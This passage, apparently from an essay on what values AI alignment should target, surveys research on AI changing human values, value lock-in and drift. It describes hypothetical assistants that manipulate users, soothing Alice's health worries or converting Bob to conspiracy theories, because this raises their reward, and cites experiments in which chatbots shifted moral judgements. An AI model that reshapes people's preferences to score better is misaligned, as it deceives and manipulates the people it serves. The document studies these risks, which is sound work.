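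Germany's 1949 constitution also has a part that cannot be amended, but that part protects human dignity. A permanent rule can therefore protect people or trap them, depending on its content.

A procedure favours whoever can take part in it. Enslaved Americans had no vote on the amendments about slavery, and people not yet born can't vote. A right to revise the target also doesn't ensure that people will notice its errors. The table compares the candidates.

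| Anchor | How precise is it? | Whose values does it favour? | Can people correct errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values at a chosen date | Fairly precise on familiar questions | People alive at that date | No |
| Average over recent decades | Depends on the period and weights | People of the recent past | Slowly |
| Average over everyone who has lived | Very imprecise, for lack of records | The dead | Hardly at all |
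| Evolved motivations | Clear on survival, vague on most moral questions | Humans in general, including their worse impulses | They can correct the AI's account of the motives, but not the motives |
| Revisable procedure | Clear steps, open result | Whoever takes part | Yes, if they recognise them |

### Moving the target

An AI that aims to satisfy people's current values can succeed by improving the world or by changing what people value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up content with an outcome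 that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind at time t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as θₜ. They compare two ways of scoring what an AI does:

real-time score = Σ R(θₜ, what happens at t)

initial score = Σ R(θ₀, what happens at t)

The real-time score uses the person's current judgement at each step, while the initial score uses their first judgement throughout. In the paper's example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. Over ten steps, the real-time score is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so an AI maximizing that score does best by converting him.

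The initial score avoids this, because Bob's original preferences still count against the exposure. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep supplying them even though he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change. All of them either allowed influence that people might not want or were so cautious that in many situations the AI could not act.

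Anchoring the target to better-informed preferences helps only partly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an AI could correct for a person's false beliefs by considering what they would want with more information, but this would not settle what the AI should do when their informed preferences change. For example, someone who knows everything about nutrition might still come to care less about their health.

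Teachers, parents and campaigners also change people's values, usually without doing anything wrong. An AI can persuade people legitimately too. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. The feedback problem arises when an AI scores better on its own measure because people have come to want something easier to provide. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a measure based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that changes what they want.

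The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests judging influence on people's values by whether they agreed to it, understood what they were getting into and were free to leave, and by whether it worked through something like argument or through direct changes to the brain. By these standards, a debating club is fine and secret manipulation is not. The standards are harder to apply to young children, who do not yet have settled values that an adult could respect.

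### Evidence on chatbots and moral views

Recent experiments show that conversations with AI can shift moral judgements for at least two weeks. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from effects on overall welfare. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas, had them discuss the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and tested them again two weeks after that.

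Participants moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their commitment to moral rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some participants may have remembered their answers instead of changing their outlook.

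A second experiment with 274 Americans suggests that the effect can extend to political opinions. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot became more committed to moral rules, and this was associated with less willingness to vote for 11 new policies on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and gun control. The chatbots had not discussed the policies. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such indirect effect.

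In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the high ratings had fallen from an average of 7.5 to 6.8. Among 26 people who had also given low ratings, the low ratings had risen from an average of 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

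Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which could explain part of this result. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out, but their sample was small and mostly young. Both teams also gave their chatbots a particular moral direction, so the experiments show that a company or government could push moral views in a direction it chose, but not that ordinary chatbots already do.

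Influence could also build up across a society. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users and repeats them, the users take this as independent support, and the AI learns from them again. In their model, N − 1 people consult one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The group becomes confident of something false if

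(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1, because the same opinions are then counted repeatedly. The model concerns a question with a correct answer, so it applies only loosely to values. People may also trust an AI less if they know it is repeating popular opinion.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. This range took a downward turn at all three version changes they could study. But when they followed individual users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. They call the evidence preliminary. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without coming to share the same values.

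Tomašev and colleagues modelled the opposite danger, that AI assistants hold people to their old values. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, their model is

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)),

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t)).

V is what a person values, E is what would suit current conditions, and M is the assistant's picture of the person's values. People learn from experience at rate w, the assistant pulls them towards its picture with strength α, and it updates that picture at rate λ. If E moves by c each step, V eventually trails it by

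(c/w) × (1 + α/λ).

In the earlier example of a moving equilibrium, with c at 0.1 and w at 0.2 per decade, values trailed conditions by 50 years. An assistant with α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1 would increase the lag to 150 years. If the assistant never updated its picture of people's values, the gap would keep growing.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour AI that adapts. But an assistant that quickly adopts its user's new values will also quickly adopt values that it or someone else caused the user to hold. Their model also assumes that some set of values suits each environment best, but people may be right to resist what their environment rewards.

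### Speeding up the genetic clock

Evolved motivations are harder for an AI to change than opinions are, because talking to people doesn't alter their genes. That protection may not last. Some companies already use polygenic scores to rank embryos, mainly by disease risk, and parents could use similar scores to choose a child's temperament.

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.2 with some disposition, and parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and scores vary about 0.71 times as much among siblings as in the whole population. The expected gain is

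0.2 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations.

If all parents did this, the population average would move about 15 times as far in one generation as in the earlier example of natural selection for obedience. The calculation is optimistic, because scores often predict less well within families. Gene editing might eventually go further, but nobody can yet safely edit the thousands of variants that influence most psychological traits.

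Changes to embryos would also take a lifetime to reach the whole population, whereas drugs and brain implants can affect adults directly. Ozempic reduces hunger, one of the oldest motivations, within weeks. Electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease have made some patients unusually impulsive. No existing treatment can reliably adjust someone's loyalty or sympathy, but a better understanding of the brain could make that possible.

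A target based on evolved motivations would then need to specify a date. If it meant whatever motivations people had at the time, an AI could change it by encouraging them to alter themselves. Defining it as the motivations of people in 2026 would keep it fixed, but the AI might go on serving motivations that no living person had. For example, if people had removed their inherited hostility to outsiders, an AI that still counted this hostility as a human value would be working against them.

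### Lock-in or open-ended change

Lock-in means fixing one set of values so firmly that later people cannot revise it. The strongest reason to avoid it is that present values may contain errors as grave as accepting slavery. Many educated people once thought slavery normal, and we might not recognise a similar error of our own. An AI that permanently enforced today's values would preserve any such error.

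Open-ended change has a different danger. If each generation approves a change that moves its values by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction, then after 50 generations values will have moved by 10 standard deviations, to a point that the first generation might find monstrous. Random steps of the same size would typically take values only 1.4 standard deviations from the start, but an AI that benefited from one direction could keep pushing values that way. Hanson's worry about cultural drift would then apply to inherited motives as well.

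Unlike lock-in, drift leaves people free to turn back, but they have to want to. A society that had stopped caring about freedom might see no reason to restore it. But the first generation's horror at such a society would not prove that anything had gone wrong, any more than the horror of Yudkowsky's judge from 1800 would.

C. S. Lewis worried about who would make such decisions. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses in a series of essays on AI, Lewis imagined one generation gaining the power to give its descendants whatever values it chose. A few hundred "conditioners" would rule over billions of later people. Lewis thought that parents who teach their children morality believe it binds them too, whereas the conditioners would stand outside morality and shape people as a poultry-keeper handles chickens.

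Carlsmith notes that the problem would remain even if everyone alive took part, because later generations could vastly outnumber them. But he thinks Lewis calls too many kinds of influence tyranny. Creating a person who loves joy differs from forcing joy on someone who wants something else, and the new person is as free to act on that love as if it had arisen by chance. He still thinks tyranny over the future is possible, for example if a dictator filled it with happy, loyal copies of himself.

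This reply is less reassuring about lock-in. Even if the founders only influenced which people came to exist, some of those people might later change their minds. An AI that enforced the founders' values would then overrule living people.

Declining to shape the future would leave its values to natural selection, accident and whoever else was willing to intervene. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer these, since nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes irreversible choices. Dearnaley likewise argues for keeping options open.

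One compromise would be to protect only what people need in order to keep revising their values, such as free debate, accurate information and the right to refuse changes to their brains. Designers would also have to limit how far the AI could influence people as they revise their values. These protections would not settle how obedient children should be or who may marry. They would not be neutral either, since a community that forbids its members to question its teachings would have to accept a freedom it rejects.
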